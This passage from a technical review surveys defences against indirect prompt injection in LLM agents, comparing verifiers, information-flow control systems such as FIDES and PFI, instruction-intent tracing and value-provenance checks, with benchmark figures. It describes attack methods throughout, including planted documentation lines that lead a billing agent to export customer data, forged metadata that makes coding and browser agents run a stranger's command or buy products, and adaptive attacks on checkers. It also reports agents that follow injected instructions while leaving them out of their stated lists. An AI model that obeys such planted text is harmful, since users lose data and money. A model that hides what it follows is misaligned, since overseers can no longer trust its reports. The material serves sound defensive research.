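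The choice of verifier also matters. The results above use GPT-5-mini, which resisted nearly all of AgentDyn's standard attacks when it ran as the agent. When GPT-4o-mini replaced it as the verifier for the GPT-4o-mini agent, attack success was slightly lower, at 1.6%, but utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%. Only 69% of the passages GPT-4o-mini flagged were real injections, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5-mini, so it masked more of the instructions the agent needed.

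Without the parameter check, the attack success rate in AgentDyn's daily-life suite rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Many of the attacks evidently used a tool that the agent expected to need anyway.

Wang and colleagues also compared their step-by-step predictions with plans for the whole task. With GPT-4o-mini, the step-by-step predictions were reliable in 65.9% of cases without attacks and 61.1% under attack, while whole plans were reliable in 10.2% of cases without attacks and 0% under attack. This comparison is uneven if a whole plan has to be right at every step, since seven independent predictions that are each 65.9% likely to be right would all be right only about 5% of the time. Still, the result helps explain why checking against an early plan rejects so much legitimate work on AgentDyn.

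### When planted text misleads the checker

One objection to all these systems is that a checker built on a language model has the same weakness as the agent. If planted text can lead the agent to treat an export as part of the migration, it may mislead the checker too. How serious this is depends on what the checker reads and what happens if it makes a mistake.

| System | Reference | What the checking model reads | After a rejection |
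|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Tool sequence and checklist from the request, plus approved departures | Validator: request and tool sequences. Isolator: request and tool outputs | Asks the user |
| Progent | Policy from the request, updated during the task | Request, latest call and its result | Returns an error, and the agent tries again |
| IPIGuard | Graph of tool calls from the request, plus extra reads | No checking model, but the model that fills in values reads tool outputs | Drops the call or simulates its result |
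| PlanGuard | List of actions from the request | Request, list, proposed action and the agent's reasoning | Blocks the action |
| SIEVE | Graph from the request, plus approved changes | Request, action, the agent's stated reason and the history | Blocks with a hint, or asks the user |
| ActGuard | Next tools predicted from the current context | Request, action and tool outputs | Masks the passage and regenerates the action |

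PlanGuard's verifier reads the agent's reasoning but doesn't read tool outputs directly. The reasoning may still repeat an attacker's argument in the agent's own words. An agent that has accepted the false migration story will give it as the reason for the export. DRIFT's validator doesn't read this reasoning, so an attacker has to make the sequence of calls itself look reasonable.

If DRIFT's isolator is misled, it leaves planted text in the context, but the validator can still stop a harmful call. If Progent's policy writer is misled, it can only propose an expansion, which a careful user may refuse. IPIGuard blocks new calls that change anything even if its model is completely misled, although the model can still fill in the wrong account number. In SIEVE and ActGuard, the model that reads the attacker's text can approve an unexpected action largely on its own.

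The response to a rejection can also help or hinder an attacker. If the agent only receives an error message, the planted text stays in its context, and the agent may try another way of following it. Girrens and Wang avoided this in SPA by ending the request after a rejection. ActGuard tries to remove the text that caused the bad action before the agent chooses again, which is safer if the verifier has found all of it.

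Most of the results above come from fixed attack texts, many of them standard templates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that such tests say little about an attacker who knows the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. The developers of DRIFT, Progent and ActGuard each tried some adaptive attacks on their own systems:

- Li and colleagues aimed at DRIFT's isolator, with handwritten text claiming that there was nothing to find and with an automated method that optimises attack texts. The attack success rate rose from 1.35% to 2.05% and 1.97%.
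- Shi and colleagues planted text urging Progent's policy writer to permit the attacker's tools, and also used an automated attack. They report only marginal increases, even with every expansion approved.
- Wang and colleagues planted text that told ActGuard's verifier to declare the passage harmless, and found no increase. Repeating the planted text many times didn't help the attacker either, but utility fell because the agent used up its attempts on repairs.

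These tests show that the checkers don't simply obey a command addressed to them, but are weaker evidence on whether the checkers can be persuaded. Li and colleagues treat the isolator as the only part of DRIFT that an attacker can target, but an attacker could also choose plausible steps that the validator would approve. Agent-E's planner, for example, often accepted planted steps that led gradually from the user's request to the attacker's aim.

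DRIFT kept most of its protection against Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks on AgentDyn, but it had already reduced much of the agent's utility on those tasks. ActGuard preserves more utility, partly because its verifier reads the attacker's text in full, but its adaptive tests covered only repetition and direct commands to that verifier. Some designers avoid exposing their verifier to the attacker's text by giving it only a structured description of the proposed change.

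## Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The software around an agent can also restrict what the planner itself reads. The agent still chooses its next step after every tool output, but it sees a version of that output without the parts an outsider may have written. If $\tilde{o}_i$ is the restricted version of tool output $o_i$, the plan becomes

$$p_t = F(g, \tilde{o}_1, \ldots, \tilde{o}_t).$$

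With empty outputs this is the fixed plan $F(g)$, and with full outputs it is an ordinary ReAct agent. The designs in between differ in how much of the outputs the planner sees.

### How FIDES labels and hides tool outputs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. Like SPA, FIDES labels every piece of data for integrity and confidentiality. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, so anything derived from several sources is open only to people who may read all of them. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in the model's context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the answer.

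Alone, this rule would cripple a ReAct agent. Once it had read a stranger's email, its whole context would be untrusted, and so would every action it proposed afterwards. FIDES gets around this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context for as long as possible:

1. When a tool returns a result, ordinary software labels each field, such as the sender, subject and body of an email.
2. If a field would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible.
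3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. The answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the planner needs to see what a variable contains, it can inspect it. The text then enters the context, which takes on the text's label from that point on.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted context. A tool that sends data out may also run in an untrusted context if every recipient already has permission to read the data.

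Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether any email requests a meeting, and inspects only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The yes or no is still untrusted, but FIDES includes the type of answer in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. An attacker can still cause a false meeting but can't describe a new task to the planner.

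*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal study of such agents, assumes that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answers. Each yes-or-no answer then gives the attacker one binary choice, so an agent that asks 20 such questions during a task gives the attacker about a million combinations of answers. Each combination still leads only to actions that the planner chose without reading the attacker's words, so frequent replanning is less dangerous here than when the planner reads raw text. But the planner has to know what to ask, so it can't learn about an obstacle that is missing from its list of expected ones.

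### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with and without the policy checks. The table shows utility without attack in each suite, and the number of successful attacks after they removed cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
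| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding text stopped most of the attacks even without the checks. The other 21 succeeded because the planner could still inspect a variable and then act on what it read. The checks stopped every attack on either agent, but they halved the ordinary agent's utility. With checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four suites, and the ordinary agent completed 42%. FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a model trained to reason at length, which handled the variables better.

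Hiding text itself reduces task completion. Without any checks, FIDES's completion rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. (The paper's introduction gives this loss as only 6.3%, which may refer to o1.) GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or inspected a variable unnecessarily.

The zero in the last row depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targets it, so the labels covered every place the attacks appear. Someone who deploys an agent has to guess which fields an outsider can write to. The tested version also left out the limits on the quarantined model's answers, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. Costa and colleagues classified about 20 of the 97 tasks as ones where the right actions or final answer depend on what the tools return.

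Many of the failures were intended. When a banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. One success is more worrying because the agent acted on a guess. The user had asked it to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject line. This broke no policy, but the hidden text might have corrected the guess.

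### Counting requests for human approval

Many commercial agents ask the user before every consequential action. Comparing FIDES, which simply blocks a forbidden action, with an agent that acts freely therefore leaves out what the labels save in human attention. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of this saving. The first is the total number of human interventions on the tasks that an agent completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ interventions each,

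$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ succeeds and } v_i \le k \,\}\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $v_i$ is the number of interventions on task $i$. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone.

PRUDENTIA is a planner built on FIDES, with three changes. First, tool descriptions include the tools' policies, and the planner tracks the label of its own context, so it can predict which calls will need approval. Second, before it inspects a variable, it must write down why it needs the text and which calls it expects to make afterwards. Third, it can ask the user to endorse the text in a variable, which then enters the context as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs and each needs a consequential action, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. If no consequential action will follow, the planner can read the text without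 asking and accept that its context becomes untrusted.

The table shows the AgentDojo results for two of the models. The ordinary agent requests approval for every consequential action, while FIDES and PRUDENTIA request it only when a policy check fails.

| Model | Planner | Completed with unlimited interventions | Completed with none | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary agent | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
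| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without any help as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, it needed more interventions than FIDES and did worse without them. Planning around the labels evidently takes a capable model, so GPT-4o's limitations probably explain much of the utility FIDES lost when it hid text from that model.

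With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost about 4 to 10 times as much per task as an ordinary agent with labels and checks, though the average was at most 7 cents in every suite.

On WASP, a benchmark of injections on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no interventions. The test was easy for PRUDENTIA because the user only wanted to upvote a post or add a comment, neither of which depends on the hidden text.

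Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions in runs without attacks, assuming that the user approved every request. For attacks, they assumed that the user would catch any harmful action. Endorsement depends more on that assumption than approval does. The user can see that something is wrong if the billing agent asks to upload the customer list, but if it asks him to endorse a long documentation page, he has to find the planted line himself. If he misses it, the line enters the context as trusted text, and the policy that requires a trusted context no longer stops the upload. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that requests to the user need careful design and leave that to future work.

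### Tasks that need the hidden text

An agent may also fail because it needed the redacted text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives some evidence on how often this happens. Its system, PFI, splits an agent into a trusted part, which sees only placeholders for untrusted data, and an untrusted part, which reads the data and has few permissions. If the trusted part needs to follow instructions in a hidden text, it can ask for them as a prompt. PFI then shows the text to the user and passes it on only if the user says they trust it. PFI also alerts the user whenever untrusted data would go into a privileged action or the final answer.

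No attack succeeded against PFI in either of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues used, but they counted any attack that led to an alert as unsuccessful, so the result depends on users refusing the flagged action. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that raised one at every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but only because they define any use of untrusted data in a privileged action as unsafe. A user who asks for a news summary by email would get an alert even if the news were harmless.

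In the main comparison, PFI completed 62% of the AgentDojo tasks and the ordinary agent 81%. On a set of tasks involving computer files, the figures were 68% and 89%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI didn't. In 55% of them, the model had used a placeholder incorrectly, and in another 21% it had asked the untrusted part a badly framed question. Most of the loss therefore came from the model mishandling hidden data, and the GPT-5 results suggest that newer models handle it better.

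Redaction can also cause repeated replanning, as the file tasks show. When the untrusted part couldn't answer a question, the trusted part received no explanation. On AgentDojo it stopped, but on the file tasks it kept trying new commands, as though a file were missing or a permission were wrong. The average task took about three times as long as with the ordinary agent. Kim and colleagues suggest having the untrusted part return one of a few predefined error messages. Girrens and Wang do something like this in SPA, whose quarantined model has to report failure in a form the planner specified in advance.

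A predefined error can indicate that the old endpoint has gone, but it can't give the billing agent the format of the new endpoint's replies, which the agent needs to change its code. FIDES could put the new address from the documentation in a variable and pass it to a tool, but the planner would have to inspect the description of the format to write the code. If the planted line is in the same passage, the planner reads that line too.

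### The case for constrained replanning

Xiang and colleagues object that models work poorly with the placeholders PFI's redaction leaves, and that some tasks need the text it hides. The second problem is more lasting, because even a better model can't repair a program using a failure log that is hidden from it. They conclude that the component that reads the outside world has to pass some information, under constraints, to the one that plans.

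They also argue that ordinary rules can't make all the resulting security decisions. A rule can forbid requests to unlisted domains, but it can't easily determine whether a new endpoint serves the user's request or quietly adds another source of data. A language model can judge this, though an attacker may mislead it. They therefore propose using a model only where rules aren't enough, and limiting both what it reads and what it may decide. Their first proposal starts with what the agent intends to do.

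### Making the agent state its instructions

An injection works only if the model treats the planted text as an instruction to follow. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose that the model list the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary software then traces where each one came from and applies a policy. It can block all outside instructions, ask the user about each one, or pass them to a judge. To question the user less often, the agent can also predict, before it opens a source, whether that source should contain instructions.

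*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, an earlier system that tests both the listing and the tracing. It works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. IntentGuard starts the reasoning with a sentence that commits the model to listing its instructions. Before the model finishes, IntentGuard has it revise the list. It then compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the context by counting shared words. If an instruction matches untrusted text, IntentGuard either asks the user, or masks the passage and reruns the model.

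Kang and colleagues attacked the system with planted text that another model kept rewriting to get past the defence. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, IntentGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% on AgentDojo, and from 100% to 8.5% on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Without an attack, utility stayed at 77.3% on AgentDojo and fell from 84% to 81% on Mind2Web.

Under the same attack on AgentDojo, the model's list left out more than a third of the instructions it followed. The model listed and carried out 19.3% of the instructions in the test, and carried out another 10.9% without listing them. Xiang and colleagues suggest training models to report their intentions faithfully, which they expect to be easier than training them to ignore everything malicious. An attacker can add "don't mention this" to the planted text, but a faithful model would list that instruction too.

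In the billing example, the agent would list both "send requests to the new address" and "export the customer list", and the software would trace both to the documentation page. Predicting whether the page should contain instructions wouldn't distinguish them, because documentation normally contains instructions. Blocking all outside instructions would leave the agent with the dead endpoint. IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, and Kang and colleagues argue that the only safe exception is a source the user has marked as trusted. To accept one instruction and reject the other, the system has to ask the user or a judge.

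### What a judge sees in the billing example

Xiang and colleagues would give the judge a structured record of the task, with the steps taken so far, the instructions the agent currently intends to follow and the source of each, together with the change that the agent now proposes. The judge doesn't read the web page. They mention the new endpoint as a change that calls for such a judgement but don't write out the record. It might look like this, with the planted export added as a second proposal:

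| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Plot last week's sales from the billing API | User |
| Step 1 | Request invoices from the old endpoint: error 410 | Billing server |
| Step 2 | Open the provider's documentation: text withheld | Provider's website |
| Proposed change A | Request invoices from the new endpoint and update the code that reads them | Documentation page |
| Proposed change B | Upload the customer list to an outside server | Documentation page |

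Change A responds to the error, fetches the same kind of data and serves the goal, so the judge has good reason to approve it. Change B needs data that the user never mentioned and sends it to a destination unrelated to the chart. The text that made the export look like part of the migration isn't in the record, so it can't influence the judge.

Without the page, the judge also can't tell whether the provider or an intruder wrote the new address. An address on the provider's own domain is reassuring, but if the provider has moved to another domain, the record looks the same as if an attacker had redirected the agent. Like DRIFT's validator, the judge can't distinguish a real requirement to register from an invented one.

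The code in change A is harder still. The planner wrote it after reading the page, so the page may have influenced it. If the record contains only "update the code", the judge can't check whether the new code also sends the invoices elsewhere. If the record includes the code, it may carry the attacker's words, for example in a comment. Xiang and colleagues say the judge may also receive "minimal supporting evidence", and a quotation from the documentation would raise the same problem. A structured record narrows the attacker's channel to the judge only if its fields have strict types and limits.

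### Checks for one tool output at a time

The last proposal puts a filter between the tool and the agent. A model writes a small program to check one particular tool output, and ordinary software runs it. In Xiang and colleagues' example, a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website. The program takes the number only from the revenue cell of the correct table and requires it to consist of digits and punctuation, so a paragraph planted elsewhere on the page never reaches the agent.

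For the billing agent, such a program might extract only an address on the provider's domain and a table of field names. That would be enough to rewrite the code and would leave out the export instruction. But for the program to be safe, the model has to write it before reading the page, when it may not know the page's layout. CaMeL's planner faces a similar problem when the tool descriptions don't specify the output format. If the program finds nothing, the agent can try a looser one, but each looser version lets more of the page through.

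### Implementations so far

Xiang and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no measurements of the full design. Kang and colleagues report results only for listing and tracing instructions, under a stricter policy than the one proposed for replanning.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a later defence with a judge of roughly the proposed kind. When the agent departs from its plan, the judge receives the expected tool, the actual tool, the planned sequence, part of the tool catalogue and the earlier calls. When the agent replans, the defence also records where each security-critical value may come from, such as the user's own words or an exact copy from a named tool's output. A separate check does read the raw output, so the attacker's text still reaches one of the models, but that model decides only whether a planted instruction determined a particular value.

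*Kaer* constrains replanning in a multi-agent system. A policy fixes which agents may receive each agent's output, and an orchestrator handles all communication between agents. A new plan keeps the finished subtasks and their results and replaces only the pending ones. These constraints limit where information can go, which is a different protection from limiting what a judge reads.

### Raising the attacker's costs

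A language model acting as a judge will sometimes make mistakes, so none of these proposals can guarantee that an injection fails. Xiang and colleagues accept this, and point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails but rarely obey an absurd command in a stranger's social media post. They think defenses for general-purpose agents should aim to preserve most of the utility, make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed, and ensure that a successful attack requires knowledge and money.

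This is a reasonable answer to the demand for perfect security, since an agent that can't read documentation or failure logs can't do much of the work people want from it. It is less convincing when many people use the same agent. An attacker who spends months on a text that gets past one popular judge can plant it on many pages, so the effort per victim may be low. Willison's objection to detectors that catch 99% of attacks also applies.

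How much a mistake matters also depends on the action. If the judge wrongly approves a new source of sales figures, the user gets a bad chart and can ask for another, but he can't take back a customer list once it has left the company. Xiang and colleagues prefer fixed rules wherever they are sufficient, so a designer could forbid uploading the list and leave only the choice of endpoint to the judge.

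They also say that in many settings an agent probably shouldn't keep using a source in which it has found an injection. ActGuard would mask the planted line on the documentation page and keep the new address. But someone who could add that line could also have changed the address, so the billing agent would do better to look for the address elsewhere or ask the user.

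## False facts that change the subgoals and leave the goal intact

If an attacker plants a false endpoint on the billing provider's documentation page, comparing the agent's new subgoal with the user's request won't reveal a conflict, because the user never specified an endpoint.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, tested defences against such attacks. They built 144 cases on AgentDojo in which planted content changes a value, such as a recipient or an amount, but leaves the intended action alone. Attacks on an undefended Qwen3.6-27B agent succeeded 93.1% of the time. Sandwiching lowered this to 72.2%, and DRIFT lowered it to 39.6%. With GPT-4o, sandwiching lowered the success rate only from 57.6% to 52.1%.

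### Forged metadata

Some false facts convince a model because they seem to come from the tool itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues studied these attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026). When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and an identifier, while the sender writes the subject and body. The agent relies on the service's fields, or metadata, to decide whom to believe. Punctuation and labels separate the fields. Ordinary software reads them by strict rules, but a language model reads them only approximately. If the body of an email imitates this layout, even inexactly, the model may mistake part of it for a second email from someone the user trusts.

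Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $A$ the planted text. In an instruction injection, the model $M$ behaves as if the planted text were part of its instructions:

$$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I + A, D_T, D_U).$$

In an agent data injection, it behaves as if the text were trusted data:

$$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I, D_T + A, D_U).$$

This definition doesn't cover every false fact. A web page that gives the wrong price doesn't need forged metadata, because the agent already relies on the page for the price.

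Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on products in general use. Web agents label each button on a page and click by label. A planted product review described a harmless button but gave it the label of the real purchase button, so an agent trying to read more reviews bought the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random labels that an attacker can't easily predict.

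They also attacked the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a user asked for the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. A stranger had posted a comment posing as the maintainer, and the agents ran the command in it. In another, the description of a proposed code change was written to look like the record of a review step. The agents assumed the review was done and merged the change without reading the actual code.

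Without defences, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the forged data in 31% to 43% of tests on structured records and 33% to 100% of tests on simplified web pages. In each test, the model only had to read one tool output and answer a question about it, such as who wrote the first comment.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack, but that his team hadn't heard of any fix, "whether shipped or planned". The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

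### Defences against forged metadata

Choi and colleagues then tested 108 data injections on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Ordinary instruction injections succeeded against the undefended agent 0.2% of the time, while data injections succeeded almost half the time.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
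| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then executes | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds unpredictable codes to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted data from the planner | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | Also restricts values by source | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0.0% |

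Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the data injections, which contain no suspicious command. The 2026 paper *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* also tested the detector on pairs of professional-sounding emails that differ in one clause. It scored only 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AlignmentCheck shows the limits of comparing an agent's actions with its goal. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and flagged the other 14 for human review. It identified the planted data as the reason in only one of those 14, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

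CaMeL's ordinary version would probably have done better without a bug that dropped the record of a value's source when the quarantined model extracted the value. The strict version stopped every attack, but utility fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Random tags kept utility at 83.3%. Most attacks that still worked against them added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, which the agent then included in a total.

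### The price of the flowers

Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent paying Joe back for flowers. Suppose the bouquet cost $45, but planted content leads the agent to conclude that it cost $180. The agent still has the right subgoals, finding the price and sending Joe the money, but it sends the wrong amount. An outside attacker gains little from this unless Joe is involved. The same weakness is more profitable when the recipient is a supplier who can influence the price the agent finds.

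A useful check has to look at each value in a tool call separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) illustrates this with messages whose text comes from outside. The user may want to send that text, as long as it doesn't also choose the recipient. A rule that makes one decision for the whole call must either block the legitimate message or allow the attack. Tracking each value's source, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls argument provenance, lets a system treat the two cases differently.

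Wang and colleagues built such a check, AuthorityFlow, in which a model does much of the judging:

1. It decides which sources may determine which facts for this particular request, and fixes these permissions before it examines any proposed value.
2. It traces each value in the proposed tool call back to the evidence behind it, including any intermediate facts.
3. It allows the call only if the evidence supports the value and comes from a permitted source.

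For the flowers, the shop's price field could set the amount, but a customer's comment on the same page couldn't. In tests with Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow reduced attack success from 93.1% to 9.0%, while utility without attacks fell from 90.3% to 82.6%. CaMeL had a 0.7% attack success rate but completed only 43.8% of the tasks. Without the check on permitted sources, AuthorityFlow's attack success rate rose to 62.5%. Giving each source the same level of trust for every task kept the attack success rate low but reduced utility to 59.7%.

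The result also depends on the checking model. When Llama-3.3-70B did the checking, attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the authoritative record. If someone has changed the shop's price field, AuthorityFlow will trace the $180 to a permitted source and approve it. Even a genuine price may be wrong for this task, since Joe could have had a discount.

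An agent can enforce a limit on the amount without identifying the best source. With a $60 cap on automatic repayments, the attacker could add at most $15 to a $45 bill. But a cap low enough for flowers would block a repayment for a flight, so someone has to know roughly what the purchase should cost. *SPILLWAY* (2026) instead restricts destinations. If an address comes from a tool output and not from the user, it must be in a field that a trusted tool uses for identities and must not also appear in free text, unless a rule delegates the choice. This would help prevent payments to a false recipient, but Joe is the right recipient here.

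The agent could also ask the user how much Joe paid. This is better than finding a price and asking the user to approve it, because the user may know the answer or can ask Joe, and the attacker can't write the reply. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking such questions at the start of a task to avoid interrupting the user later.

### Reproducing a bug

In Xiang and colleagues' bug report example, the command for reproducing the bug downloads and runs a test program. The program may be what the agent needs, or it may steal passwords from the developer's computer.

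Tracing the command to its source doesn't show whether the agent should trust it, because the person who reported the bug is the natural source for instructions on reproducing it but may also be a stranger. Requiring a maintainer's approval would help only if the agent could reliably tell who gave it, and Choi and colleagues showed that forged metadata can easily mislead an agent about this.

Xiang and colleagues see a conflict between the user's request, which seems to permit whatever is needed to reproduce the bug, and a sensible rule against running unknown code without approval. They argue that even a perfect model couldn't resolve this conflict alone, because the developer or the company has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the agent runs the program in an isolated environment with no passwords or network access, a malicious program can do much less damage, but a program that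 needs the network won't work.

Asking the developer is less useful if the developer can't tell from the command what it will run. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a software project contained no malicious code. One of its components failed on first use and told the agent to run a setup command, which fetched harmful code from the attacker's server. The agent treated this as routine error recovery. An agent that replans only after errors is still vulnerable, because the attacker can create both the error and the supposed fix. Mozilla's researchers recommend showing what a command will actually execute.

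### Approving what looks routine

The July study found that confirmation prompts gave little protection against forged metadata. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but didn't identify the button. Claude Code showed its installation command and described it as the maintainer's suggestion. The agent had accepted this false claim from the attacker, so its prompt repeated the claim to the user who was supposed to catch it. Choi and colleagues judged that users would probably approve, but they didn't measure how often real users did.

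Some evidence on how people handle prompts in general comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

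A Hyrax blog post, apparently relaying Anthropic's tests, gives more direct evidence. Human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject many for reasons unrelated to security.

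Anthropic and Microsoft still rely on prompts that ask developers whether they trust a project. Both cited the prompt when they declined a security firm's reports of a file-reading flaw. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the firm's Gal Weizman objects that refusing to trust a project makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

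False facts can also mislead automated reviewers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers a demonstration by the AI Now Institute against Claude Code and Codex. A project's files described a malicious script as a normal part of the security check the user had requested, and the automated reviewers let the agents run it.

The wording of an approval prompt can affect whether an attack is caught. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when ordinary software described the exact action, compared with 30% when the agent described it, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests. The study didn't test people. An exact description also wouldn't expose the flower price, because "$180 to Joe" accurately describes what the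 agent is about to do, so the user needs to see where the amount came from.

### Second readings and independent sources

Replanning frequency matters less for a false fact than for a planted instruction, because the agent may need to read the fact only once. IsolateGPT's fixed plan lowered the success rate of data injections from 49.1% to 40.7%, a difference of nine cases that could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues suspect that even this reduction came from the executor paying closer attention to the expected format. CaMeL without policies also fixes the plan and roughly halved the rate, but Choi and colleagues credit its handling of untrusted data for that drop.

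Replanning can correct a false fact if the agent consults an independent source. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of giving the agent a false price that it believes. If the agent checks two independent sources and pays only when they agree, the chance that both are false is 0.25%, and the agent pays a false price only if the two false prices also match. In about 9.5% of cases, one source is right and the other wrong, so the agent has to investigate further or ask the user. Checking again doesn't help if the agent simply uses the latest price, because the risk is still 5% however many times it looks.

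Sources are often less independent than they seem. Two websites may copy the same price, and the attacker may be able to write to both. A saved copy isn't an independent check either. If the stored invoice in the example from Girrens and Wang contains a planted account number, replanning from it the next day would return the same number.

None of these studies varied how often the agent replanned, but Wang and colleagues tested a related remedy. When AuthorityFlow rejected a value, another component proposed a replacement, which had to pass the same check. This raised the share of tasks that the Qwen agent completed under attack from 27.1% to 58.3%, while the attack success rate stayed at 9.0%. The system replaced a value because its source was unsuitable, not because a set number of steps had passed.

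The timing of a correction also matters, because replanning after the payment to Joe won't bring the money back. The coding agent likewise needs an alternative before it runs the stranger's program. It can sometimes write its own test from the bug description, but this won't work if the bug appears only in the reporter's setup.
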